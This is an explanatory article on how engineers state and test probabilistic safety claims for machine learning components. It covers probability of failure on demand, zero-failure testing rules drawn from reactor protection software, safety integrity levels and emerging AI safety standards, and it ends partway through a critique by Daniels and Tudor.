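# Probabilistic Safety Claims for Machine Learning Components

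## What a probabilistic safety claim says and why machine learning calls for one

A probabilistic safety claim is a statement of how often a component will fail dangerously and how confident the assessor is in that figure. One example is "fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands, with 95% confidence". Engineers have long made such claims about valves, relays and pumps, and also about the software that shuts down nuclear reactors, though the software claims have been more disputed. These claims are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

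A machine learning component is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Most today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose parameters a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Neural networks detect pedestrians in camera images, screen photographs of the eye for disease and answer customers' questions. Nobody can tell from the parameters which inputs a network will get wrong. Several researchers have concluded from this that safety claims about machine learning have to be probabilistic. The conclusion is sound, though one common argument for it, that machine learning is random, supports it less than it seems to.

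### The probability of failure on demand

A demand is one occasion on which a component must act correctly, such as one image to classify or one emergency to respond to. In a safety claim, a failure is a wrong response with dangerous consequences, and someone has to decide which responses count. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French aerospace, rail and car engineers, uses the example of a pedestrian detector. Missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic, while reporting one who is not there makes the car brake unnecessarily, which is bad but less serious. A claim that counts both errors as failures can give a very different probability of failure from one that counts only missed pedestrians.

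There must also be a procedure, called the oracle, for deciding whether each output was a failure. For reactor software, this may mean comparing the output with a written specification. For an image classifier, it usually means comparing the output with a label that a person attached to the image. Labels can be wrong, so an oracle that relies on them can miss real failures or flag acceptable outputs.

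The remaining ingredient is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the component meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, combines the three into the probability of failure on demand, or pfd:

pfd = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the component fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes that the component always responds to x in the same way and that the oracle makes no mistakes.

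Suppose a machine's camera must recognise a person in the machine's path in three kinds of scene: daylight (probability 0.9), rain (0.0999) and glare from a low sun (0.0001). It always succeeds in daylight and rain and always fails in glare, so its pfd is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If the owner moves the machine to a site where one scene in a hundred has glare, the pfd rises a hundredfold to 0.01, even though the software hasn't changed. A pfd therefore applies to a component in a particular use, and a claim that doesn't state the use is incomplete.

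The same weighting explains why a count of faults is a poor guide to safety. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Testing hard or suspicious inputs is useful for finding faults, but the fraction of those tests that fail doesn't estimate the pfd unless testers correct for how rarely such inputs occur.

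People in machine learning know this quantity as generalisation error, a classifier's expected error on new data. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the two are the same sum when each answer is scored as right or wrong and the weights come from the operational profile. Strictly, the match also requires every misclassification to be dangerous. Taking the error rate on a published test set as the pfd is usually a mistake, because the developers of a test set seldom choose its images in the proportions that a deployed system will meet. Delseny and colleagues expect performance to be worse in operation than on the dataset, since real life is more varied.

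Some components operate continuously, so their use doesn't divide naturally into separate demands. For these the usual metric is a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of use. Zhao and colleagues contrast flight control software, which operates continuously, with the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, which acts only when needed, perhaps after years.

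One metric can be converted into the other, given the number of demands per hour. Delseny and colleagues do this for a detector that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, a car might meet an obstacle every minute, so the rate is 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 failures per hour, or one in about 17 hours of driving. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same detector fails once in 1,000 hours. The conversion assumes that town and country obstacles are equally hard to see, which they may well not be. But it is useful because it shows that whether 99.9% is good enough depends on how often the demands come.

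### The two numbers in a claim

The claim "fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, with 95% confidence" contains two numbers that measure different things. The one in 10,000 is a bound on the component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) in its use. Even an assessor who knew the pfd exactly could not predict whether the next demand would end in failure, because they could not tell which demand would come next. This uncertainty about which events will occur is called aleatory uncertainty. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence for the bound. A fixed component in a fixed use has a definite pfd, but the assessor does not know it. More testing reduces this epistemic uncertainty but does not change the pfd.

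The 95% can also mean two things. On the frequentist reading, it describes the method. If many assessors tested many components this way, at least 95% of the upper limits they calculated would be at or above the true values. On the Bayesian reading, it is the probability, given everything the assessor knows, that the pfd is below the limit. This requires a prior, a statement of what the assessor believed before the tests. Delseny and colleagues ask assessors to state which interpretation they use in every probabilistic assessment. They prefer the Bayesian one for very rare events, because no one will ever observe the long-run frequency of such events.

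A little arithmetic shows why the second number deserves as much attention as the first. Say an assessor gives a probability of 99% to the claim that the pfd is at most 0.0001, and has no idea what the pfd is if the claim is false. In the worst case the component then fails every time. The assessor's probability of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, which is about 0.0101. That is a hundred times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. (Conservative Bayesian inference, a family of methods for reasoning from partial beliefs, builds on worst cases like this one.)

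Many classifiers also output a confidence figure with each answer, for instance "stop sign, 0.98". This figure is neither of the two numbers in a safety claim. A typical network computes a raw score for each possible label and then applies the softmax function, which makes the scores positive and makes them add up to one. The results have the form of probabilities, but the calculation does not ensure that they match how often the network is right. A network could attach 0.99 to every answer and be wrong one time in ten. Delseny and colleagues note that a network can be wrong with a high softmax score on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error).

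Engineers can calibrate the scores, which means adjusting them against a separate set of labelled data until answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Calibrated scores are much more useful, for example for deciding when to hand a case to a human, but each score still describes only one answer to one input. To derive a pfd from the scores, an assessor would have to average over the operational profile and would need evidence that the calibration holds there too. The assessor would then have to judge how strong that evidence is, which is the epistemic question again.

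### Kinds of unpredictability

People who call machine learning unpredictable can mean several different things, which affect a safety claim in different ways. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, call a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if, in addition, probability theory can describe the outcomes. Some non-deterministic processes have no known probabilities.

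Training is non-deterministic in this sense. Their example is an imaginary lender that trains a model to predict credit scores. If the lender runs the same code many times on different subsets of the data, it gets different models, and the same applicant receives a range of scores. Two applicants may be clearly distinct under some models and indistinguishable under others. They stress, however, that each finished model always gives the same output for the same input. For a safety assessor who receives one finished network, the randomness of training is already settled. It matters again when the developer retrains, because the new network is a different component with a different pfd, and test results from the old one do not automatically apply to it.

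Some systems draw their outputs at random while in use. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The formula for the pfd still works if F(x), which was 0 or 1, is redefined as the probability of failure on x, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

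Two components with the same pfd can differ in ways that matter in practice. One might always fail on a particular 1% of its demands, while another fails on every demand with probability 1%. Both have a pfd of 0.01. If the user notices a failure and retries the same demand, the first component always fails again. The second fails again with probability only 1% if its attempts are independent, so it fails twice in a row with probability 1 in 10,000. It is an empirical question which of the two a real language model resembles.

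Numerical variation is less visible. Computers round their arithmetic, so the order in which a chip adds up a long list of numbers can change the last digits of the total. Cooper and colleagues describe how PyTorch, a widely used software library, selects the fastest way to run the code during training, which introduces variation that is non-deterministic but not stochastic in their sense. The library has a deterministic mode, but it is considerably slower. Rounding can also vary when a trained network runs. The differences are usually tiny, but they may change the label given to an input close to the boundary between two labels, which is a reason to test on the hardware and software that will be used in service.

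With all of these sources switched off, a frozen network always gives the same label to the same image. Even so, an engineer looking at a new image cannot predict which label the network will give it, or whether changing a few pixels will alter that label. This unpredictability in a deterministic system is called apparent non-determinism, and it is a large part of the case for probabilistic claims.

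### The argument from apparent non-determinism

Zhao and colleagues argue that two features of networks increase their apparent non-determinism. Networks are black boxes, in that their workings do not help an engineer predict what they will do with new data. They also lack traceable requirements. In conventional safety software, an engineer can trace each written requirement to the code that implements it, whereas a network has a training set, which is at best an incomplete description of the task. The apparent non-determinism strengthens the case for probabilistic measures, but it also makes the probabilities of critical failures "notoriously hard to estimate". Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) go further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, writing that apparent non-determinism "explicitly requires" probabilistic claims.

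The agreement between these two papers is weaker support than agreement between independent papers would be, because Xingyu Zhao co-wrote both and the later paper cites the earlier one for this step. Both cite Johnson (2018), *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment*, for apparent non-determinism itself. Chris Johnson, then a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, described his paper as one that "struggles to retain the foundations of risk assessment". He wrote in the abstract that artificial intelligence makes it hard to reason about the probability and consequences of accidents, because a control system must use old training data to guide its response to new situations.

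Johnson worries that the familiar method of multiplying likelihoods by consequences may stop working, which could be taken as a reason to distrust numerical claims about machine learning. Zhao, Dong and their co-authors draw the opposite conclusion, making their own argument that unpredictability creates a need for probabilities.

Johnson's idea of non-determinism also seems to have covered more than one concern. In *Techniques for Supporting the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, a coursework brief for students in 2016–17, he was concerned with software whose behaviour changes as it learns and adapts. Such software is harder to assess than a frozen network, because its pfd may change while the assessor is measuring it. The networks that Zhao, Dong and their colleagues assess do not change in this way, since their developers freeze them before use. Two years later,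 in *Identifying the Major Safety Concerns from Machine Learning*, Johnson asked his students whether training sets would be sufficient for less constrained real environments, a concern that does apply to frozen networks.

The main difficulty with the argument is that it appears to apply equally to conventional software, which needs probabilities even though it is deterministic and its engineers can read every line. Zhao explains that a fault in a frozen program causes a failure every time a triggering input arrives, but the assessor does not know which inputs are triggers (epistemic uncertainty) or which inputs will arrive (aleatory uncertainty). Together these make failure uncertain, and neither has anything to do with learning. So if machine learning needs probabilities because its failures are uncertain, every program of any size needs them for the same reason.

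One reply, from Delseny and colleagues, is that machine learning is random in a way ordinary software is not. They start from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which distinguishes random errors, such as a chip failing at an unpredictable time, from systematic errors, which have a definite cause in the design. The standard covers both kinds for hardware but only systematic errors for software, so software engineers have to find and remove errors but don't have to state a failure rate. Machine learning models, they argue, are stochastic by nature and therefore have random errors too, so a model's specification should include an acceptable error rate, as it would for a hardware part.

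The recommendation is good, but the reason given for it does not quite hold for a frozen network. Cooper and her co-authors would object that the training is stochastic, not the finished network. If a finished network misreads a certain image, it will misread it every time, which is a systematic error by the standard's definition. The argument does hold for language models with sampled outputs.

For a small conventional program, an assessor can argue that it contains no dangerous faults at all, instead of giving a probability of failure. Zhao and colleagues describe much of the careful development work behind safety software as evidence for a pfd of exactly zero. Written requirements, code that a person can trace back to them, and mathematical proof all support this argument. An assessor who finds the evidence convincing may see little need to discuss failure probabilities, and their use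 for conventional software has been controversial for decades.

For most networks, developers cannot claim that there will be no errors. They expect some, and accept a network because it makes few enough of them. Part of the error may be impossible to remove. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a task, and it is above zero whenever the correct answer is unsettled, as when two equally good experts disagree about whether an image shows disease. Where the right answer is always clear, the Bayes error can be zero, and Zhao and colleagues hope that a developer might one day have some confidence in having eliminated the remaining error. If a component will sometimes fail, the natural question is how often, which a pfd or a failure rate measures. This seems to be the strongest argument for probabilistic claims, and it does not rely on calling the network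 non-deterministic.

Machine learning also makes a correct result on one input weaker evidence that similar inputs will be handled correctly. Zhao compares a network with a calculator programmed to ignore spaces. Once the calculator has added 17 and 25 correctly, there is no need to test the same sum with a space in the middle, because anyone reading the code can see that it treats both inputs the same way. A network, however, can give different labels to two photographs that look identical to a person. Conventional programs can also change behaviour unexpectedly between similar inputs, so the difference is one of degree. But engineers can read a conventional program's code to identify some of the inputs it will treat alike, whereas with a network they mostly have to run tests to find out.

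The features of machine learning that remove the alternatives to a probability also make the probability harder to obtain. Dong and colleagues list the obstacles for image classifiers. Assessors must learn an operational profile from sparse data, over a space with one dimension for each pixel value. They need an accurate oracle for images that no one has labelled. They must also know how inputs vary within a small neighbourhood, how to find rare errors there, and how to choose which neighbourhoods to examine when there are far too many to cover.

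Some theorems bound a classifier's error on new data by its error on the training data plus a margin that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but a useful bound can require an impractical number of examples. Delseny and colleagues calculate that, under one classical theorem of this type, a network with a VC dimension (a measure of complexity) of 100,000 needs at least 10^15 training examples for a margin of one in 100,000. Collecting that many labelled images at a million per second would take more than 30 years. Tighter theorems exist for some cases, but Delseny and colleagues saw no practical way, when they wrote, to use such theorems to get from errors on a dataset to a guarantee about the real world.

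That leaves tests on demands that represent real use, and the number of tests a claim needs grows quickly as the claimed pfd shrinks.

A bound on the failure probability with a stated confidence is harder to misuse than a number given alone. A lone number that nobody can estimate well can be worse than none, because it lends false precision to a guess. With a bound, thin evidence gives a visibly loose result. Even a loose bound is useful. If an assessor can show only that a component's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below one in a hundred, the component should not be the sole protection against a serious accident.

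Some safety claims about a system containing a neural network need not be probabilistic. A component with no connection to the outside world cannot leak data over one, whatever the network computes. A mechanical stop can limit how far an arm swings, whatever the software commands. These arguments rely on something outside the network, so they do not help where the system's safety depends on the network getting the answer right.

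### A score of 0.18 against a threshold of 0.25

In practice, the second number tends to be left out. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) hold that a credible safety argument for a self-driving vehicle must show that the vehicle passed each type of test because it operated safely and not simply by chance. A pass alone cannot show this, because its strength as evidence depends on how easily an unsafe system could also have passed.

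*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) illustrates statistical reasoning with an imaginary organisation that sets a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new AI system. Testing and field data give the system an estimated risk score of 0.18. Because this is below the threshold, the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment. The example doesn't give an interval around the 0.18 or the number of tests.

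The omission is odd, because the same authors ask for these things elsewhere. They list confidence bounds on harm rates among the uses of statistical reasoning, and one of their templates requires a measured risk to lie below its threshold "within statistical confidence interval". The scenario is only a sketch, and a risk score need not be a probability; it could be a weighted total of expert ratings. But suppose the score was simply the fraction of tests that the system failed, and the tests were independent trials, so that given the failure probability, the outcome of one test carried no information about the others. Then the verdict depends on how many tests there were.

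| Failures | Tests | Observed fraction | One-sided 95% upper bound | Below 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | 0.18 | about 0.29 | No |
| 18 | 100 | 0.18 | just over 0.25 | No |
| 27 | 150 | 0.18 | about 0.24 | Yes |
| 180 | 1,000 | 0.18 | about 0.20 | Yes |

The bound in each row is the failure probability at which that few failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For 9 failures in 50 tests it is about 0.29, well over the threshold. That result is weak evidence because a system that fails with probability exactly 0.25, the threshold itself, would produce nine or fewer failures in 50 tests about 16% of the time. The same system would almost never produce 180 or fewer failures in 1,000 tests. An organisation that looks only at the observed failure rate, which is 0.18 in both cases, treats the two results as equally strong evidence.

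Even the last row accounts only for the sampling error that comes from running a finite number of tests. An imperfect oracle can invalidate its conclusion. If the reviewers miss a quarter of all failures and raise no false alarms, the 180 failures they recorded correspond to about 240 real ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.20 to about 0.27, above the threshold again. Test inputs that are easier than real ones would also make the bound too low, and the test results alone could not show by how much.

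The assumption of independence can also fail. Suppose the testers made the 1,000 tests by writing 50 questions in 20 slightly different wordings each, and the system either handled all 20 versions of a question or failed on all of them. The 180 failures would then represent 9 failed questions out of 50. If the questions were drawn from real use, the upper bound would again be 0.29.

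## Reactor protection software: how much failure-free testing can show

A nuclear reactor's protection system rarely has to act. When sensor readings show a dangerous condition, such as a broken coolant pipe, it must shut the reactor down and keep it in a safe state. Each such event is one demand, so the natural measure of the system's reliability is its probability of failure on demand (pfd).

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a plan to test a system of this kind whose primary protection ran on software. The target was a pfd of one in 1,000, which is modest for a nuclear plant but was acceptable because other defences backed up the software, notably a simple secondary system that contained no software. The regulator's licensing process relied on qualitative arguments, and the utility volunteered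 the test as separate evidence.

The utility had a simulator that could produce realistic emergencies and a trustworthy oracle for judging the system's responses, both of which assessors of machine learning often lack. The testers would pick a type of emergency at random, according to how likely each type was, and then pick details such as the size and position of a pipe break. Everyone involved agreed that these demands were statistically representative of real ones and that they could tell whether the system had handled each demand correctly. The remaining question was how many demands the system had to handle.

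### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the true pfd is p and the tests are independent trials. The probability that the system handles n demands in a row without failing is then (1 − p)^n. A system right at the limit, with p = 0.001, would get through 1,000 demands about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the pfd is any lower. The run has to be long enough that a system at the limit would rarely survive it. If "rarely" means with probability at most α, then:

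(1 − p)^n ≤ α

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

A run of n failure-free demands supports a pfd below p with confidence 1 − α if n is at least ln(α)/ln(1 − p). For 99% confidence in a pfd below one in 1,000, this is −4.60517/−0.0010005, or 4,603 demands after rounding up. The parties had settled on 5,000, which leaves a small margin. A pfd below one in 10,000 requires 46,050 demands at the same confidence. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the number of demands needed is about 4.6/p for 99% confidence and 3/p for 95%.

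Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the claimed pfd. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more tests, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%, whereas each tenfold reduction in the claimed pfd takes ten times as many.

The rule can reject good software. Software with a pfd of one in 10,000, ten times better than the target, would still have about a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 demands. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs software much better than the claim.

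The result also depends on the oracle. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, a run of 4,603 demands with no detected failures supports a pfd below one in 500, because the test bounds only the rate of detectable failures.

Littlewood and Wright call independence an idealisation, but a reasonable one for a reactor. Real demands come far apart, and the system restarts after each shutdown, so it should retain little state from one demand to the next. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) make the same argument about nuclear protection systems in general. They also report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated, with high confidence, a pfd of one in 1,000 for the primary protection software at Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England.

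### When the test fails

Testing stops at the first failure because the regulator would not accept protection software with a known fault. This is so even though one failure in 6,636 demands statistically supports the same claim as none in 4,603. The developers have to find and remove the fault, and someone must then decide how long the repaired software has to run without failing.

One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. Littlewood and Wright point out that this is less cautious than it looked, because it ignores not only the successes before the failure but also the failure itself, which is evidence against the software. An early failure may indicate poor development or a problem that is hard to solve in software. Anyone who keeps restarting the test this way will also eventually accept almost any software. A system with a pfd of exactly one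 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each attempt, so after 69 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once, even if nobody has improved it.

Their alternative starts from a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates it on all demands so far, including those before the repair. The first test then needs 4,602 clean demands, one fewer than under the frequentist rule. If one demand fails, the total must reach 6,635. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must therefore handle another 5,635 without failing, more than in the original test. After a failure on the last demand, it needs only 2,033 more. A failure on demand 2,033 would require another 4,602, the same as the original test, so repeating that test is too lenient after any earlier failure.

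Littlewood and Wright are not satisfied with this version either, because a late failure makes the next test shorter than the one the system has just failed. They trace the problem to the form of the requirement. A 99% bound on the pfd does not limit how high the pfd might be in the remaining 1% of cases, and it doesn't tell the user the probability that the system will work when needed. They prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, the probability of no failure in the next m demands after n demands without a failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 failure-free demands, this is 99% for the next 46 but only 82% for the next 1,000.

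The table compares the requirements, all of which start from the same 4,602 demands.

| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% probability that the pfd is below 0.001 | Total for 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 | Total for 82% probability of no failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

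Under the predictive requirements, each failure means at least another full-length test, whenever it happens, because it raises the assessor's average estimate of the pfd. That estimate is 1/4,604 (about 0.00022) after 4,602 demands without failure, and 2/6,637 (about 0.00030) after 6,635 demands with one failure. Both results give the same 99% bound, but the second system is more likely to fail on its next demand.

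For a frequentist who uses the first column of totals, allowing a second test after a failure can raise the risk of accepting a system with a pfd of exactly 0.001 above the stated 1%. Such a system has a 1% chance of passing the first test. If the repair changes nothing, it has a further 0.6% chance of failing the first test and then passing the second, which brings the total risk to about 1.6%. Repeating the original test as the second test would add nearly 1% instead of 0.6%.

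The calculations assume that the repair leaves the pfd unchanged. Littlewood and Wright give the developers no credit for removing a fault because a single fault may contribute almost nothing to the pfd. But a repair could also introduce a new and worse fault. They concede that their model is not conservative enough in this respect and say that a better one would be hard to build. This weakness matters more for a neural network. A programmer who corrects one line can argue that the rest of the code still behaves as before, but a retrained network is a new component. Unless the developer can show that the old results still apply, it is safer to count the old failures and none of the old successes.

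### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that operates continuously, the same reasoning uses a failure rate λ. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), and the failure-free time that a claim needs is:

t = −ln(α) / λ

Civil aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that suggests this target is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. To support the target at 99% confidence, testers would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which is about 525,000 years, or more than five centuries with 1,000 copies running in parallel.

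Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait, on average, over 1.1 million years to see a single failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

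Bayesian statistics does not justify the claim. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no useful prior belief and sees t hours without failure should give the system even odds of surviving another t hours. Such an assessor would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours. An assessor who arrives at a median of a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must have more or less believed that figure before the tests began.

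Both papers then considered ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the way software improves as developers remove faults. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, after 40 failures the test time needed was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth curve to six experimental programs and extended it to the aviation target. Finding the last fault that had to be removed to meet the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

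Redundancy can reduce failures less than expected, because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli recount, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly to show that it is low enough, which brings back the original problem of verifying a very low failure rate by testing. The same caution applies to a group of neural networks that vote, especially if they learned from the same data.

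A developer's past success adds only limited evidence of reliability. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable system ten times out of ten, and the assessor started with no view of the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, and usually nobody can establish that the earlier ten systems were ultra-reliable. Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that assessors could formally combine such evidence with test results, but expected the gain to fall well short of the target.

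Butler and Finelli identify an exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly, a short test can cover centuries of use. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because such systems do not run in real time. They also warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input and that checking the answers takes time.

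The exception has become more important as computers have become faster. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a review of the pair's own earlier paper, agrees that much longer simulated tests are now feasible, but adds that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. Many machine learning components are in this position. A classifier can process millions of images in a day, but the result is only as good as the labels and the choice of images.

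According to the 2011 review, the pfd an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini had therefore proposed no fixed limit, although other authors often credited them with one, typically 10^-4 or 10^-5. British nuclear guidelines did set a limit as a matter of policy, allowing no one to assume a pfd better than 10^-4 for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was right. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from a pfd of 10^-7 for the protection system at Sizewell B to 10^-9 for that of the EPR, a newer type of reactor then proposed for Britain.

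Airliners are much safer than testing alone can show. Bishop (2013) illustrates this in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* Suppose testing can show only that each critical system fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems on each aircraft and 50 million flight hours a year, there could be up to 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number at the time was about 40, from all causes.

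Bishop proposes to close part of the gap by counting the repairs that developers make in service. In his example, avionics software contains one dangerous fault, engineers have a one-in-ten chance of removing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident. The fault then causes an average of about ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet, provided the aircraft stay on the ground during each repair attempt. This average does not depend on the failure rate. Bishop acknowledges that the first users may face a higher risk than later ones. The argument also applies only if the software has a small number of separate faults that engineers can remove for good, and it is unclear whether a neural network's errors are of this kind.

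Another approach is to pair complex software with something very simple. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, describes a system with two channels. Channel A does the main job and is too complex for anyone to believe it perfect, so assessors test it. Channel B does nothing except bring the system to a safe state, and is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The probability of a dangerous failure is then at most:

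C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here C is the probability that a common cause defeats both channels, P_A is the probability that channel A fails, and P_B is the probability that channel B is imperfect. With C at 10^-5 and the other two at 10^-3, the total is 1.1 × 10^-5, nearly all of it from the common cause. Channel A could be a neural network, but channel B must recognise danger by simple means, which is easy for a high temperature but very hard for a pedestrian.

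### Safety integrity levels and the documents on AI

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a band of required reliability. The last two columns of the table show the approximate minimum evidence needed to place a function inside its band with 99% confidence. These figures come from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

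| SIL | pfd, for functions that act rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 46 | 460,000 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 460 | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 4,600 | 46 million |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 46,000 | 460 million |

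The reactor test therefore reaches the edge of SIL 3. For a function in continuous use, demonstrating SIL 3 would take 46 million hours of failure-free testing, or more than 5,000 years on a single machine.

Annex D of Part 7 of the standard, which is guidance and not a requirement, gives its own version of these figures. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reprint them in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They are ten times as large as Ladkin and Littlewood's. For SIL 4 on demand at 99% confidence, the annex gives 460,000 failure-free demands, while Ladkin and Littlewood give 46,000. Both figures follow from the zero-failure rule, but the annex uses the strict end of each band and Ladkin and Littlewood use the lenient end. The annex's SIL 4 figure therefore supports a pfd below 10^-5.

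Ladkin and Littlewood are more worried about developers who simply plug in their hours of past operation. They insist that the oracle must have caught every failure and that the inputs in the new use must have exactly the same distribution as in the old one. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will occasionally fail, however good its record in the old use.

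Mathematically, the old and new profiles don't have to match exactly when the component treats each demand separately. If the probability of every set of inputs differs by at most δ between the two profiles, the pfd also differs by at most δ. But a claim of one in 10,000 carries over only if the profiles agree to within a fraction of one in 10,000, and an assessor can seldom show that for camera images.

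A SIL is also weaker evidence of software reliability than it appears from the table. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the standard sets a reliability target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's share of it. Instead, the standard recommends development methods, with stricter ones for higher levels. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that specialists still disagreed about what reliability one could infer from using those methods.

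The standards bodies are writing companion documents for AI. The one already in print is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged. It is a technical report, so it informs developers without binding them. It classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can apply to them, and their uses by their effect on the system. For each combination, it gives what its introduction calls a "qualitative overview" of the relative risk. It includes statistical evaluation among the design measures, and an annex discusses how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI.

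A technical specification in several parts, TS 22440, is to follow. Part 1 will contain requirements on properties, risk factors, methods and architectures. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a project and describes it as a companion to the applicable functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain worked examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

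These documents do not yet provide a binding numerical method specific to machine learning. TR 5469 cannot impose one, and TS 22440 was still in draft at the last recorded stages. An assessor who needs a number can take the target from the SIL bands and the amount of evidence from the zero-failure rule, but must justify the operational profile, the oracle and the independence of the tests with little help from the standards.

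### Whether software failures have probabilities

Daniels and Tudor, who work at two British software companies, reject the whole approach and argue that reliability statistics apply only to hardware. Metal corrodes and fatigues, and manufactured parts vary, but software, they say, has none of these problems. Its failures are systematic, which means the same circumstances always produce the same failure. They suggest that a program's reliability is either one or zero.

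They mainly dispute the assumption that each run has the same probability of success. They imagine a program whose counter wraps round to zero after 65,535, which makes the output wrong. The program works 65,535 times and is certain to fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that running a million copies for one hour each can show that any copy will run for two hours.

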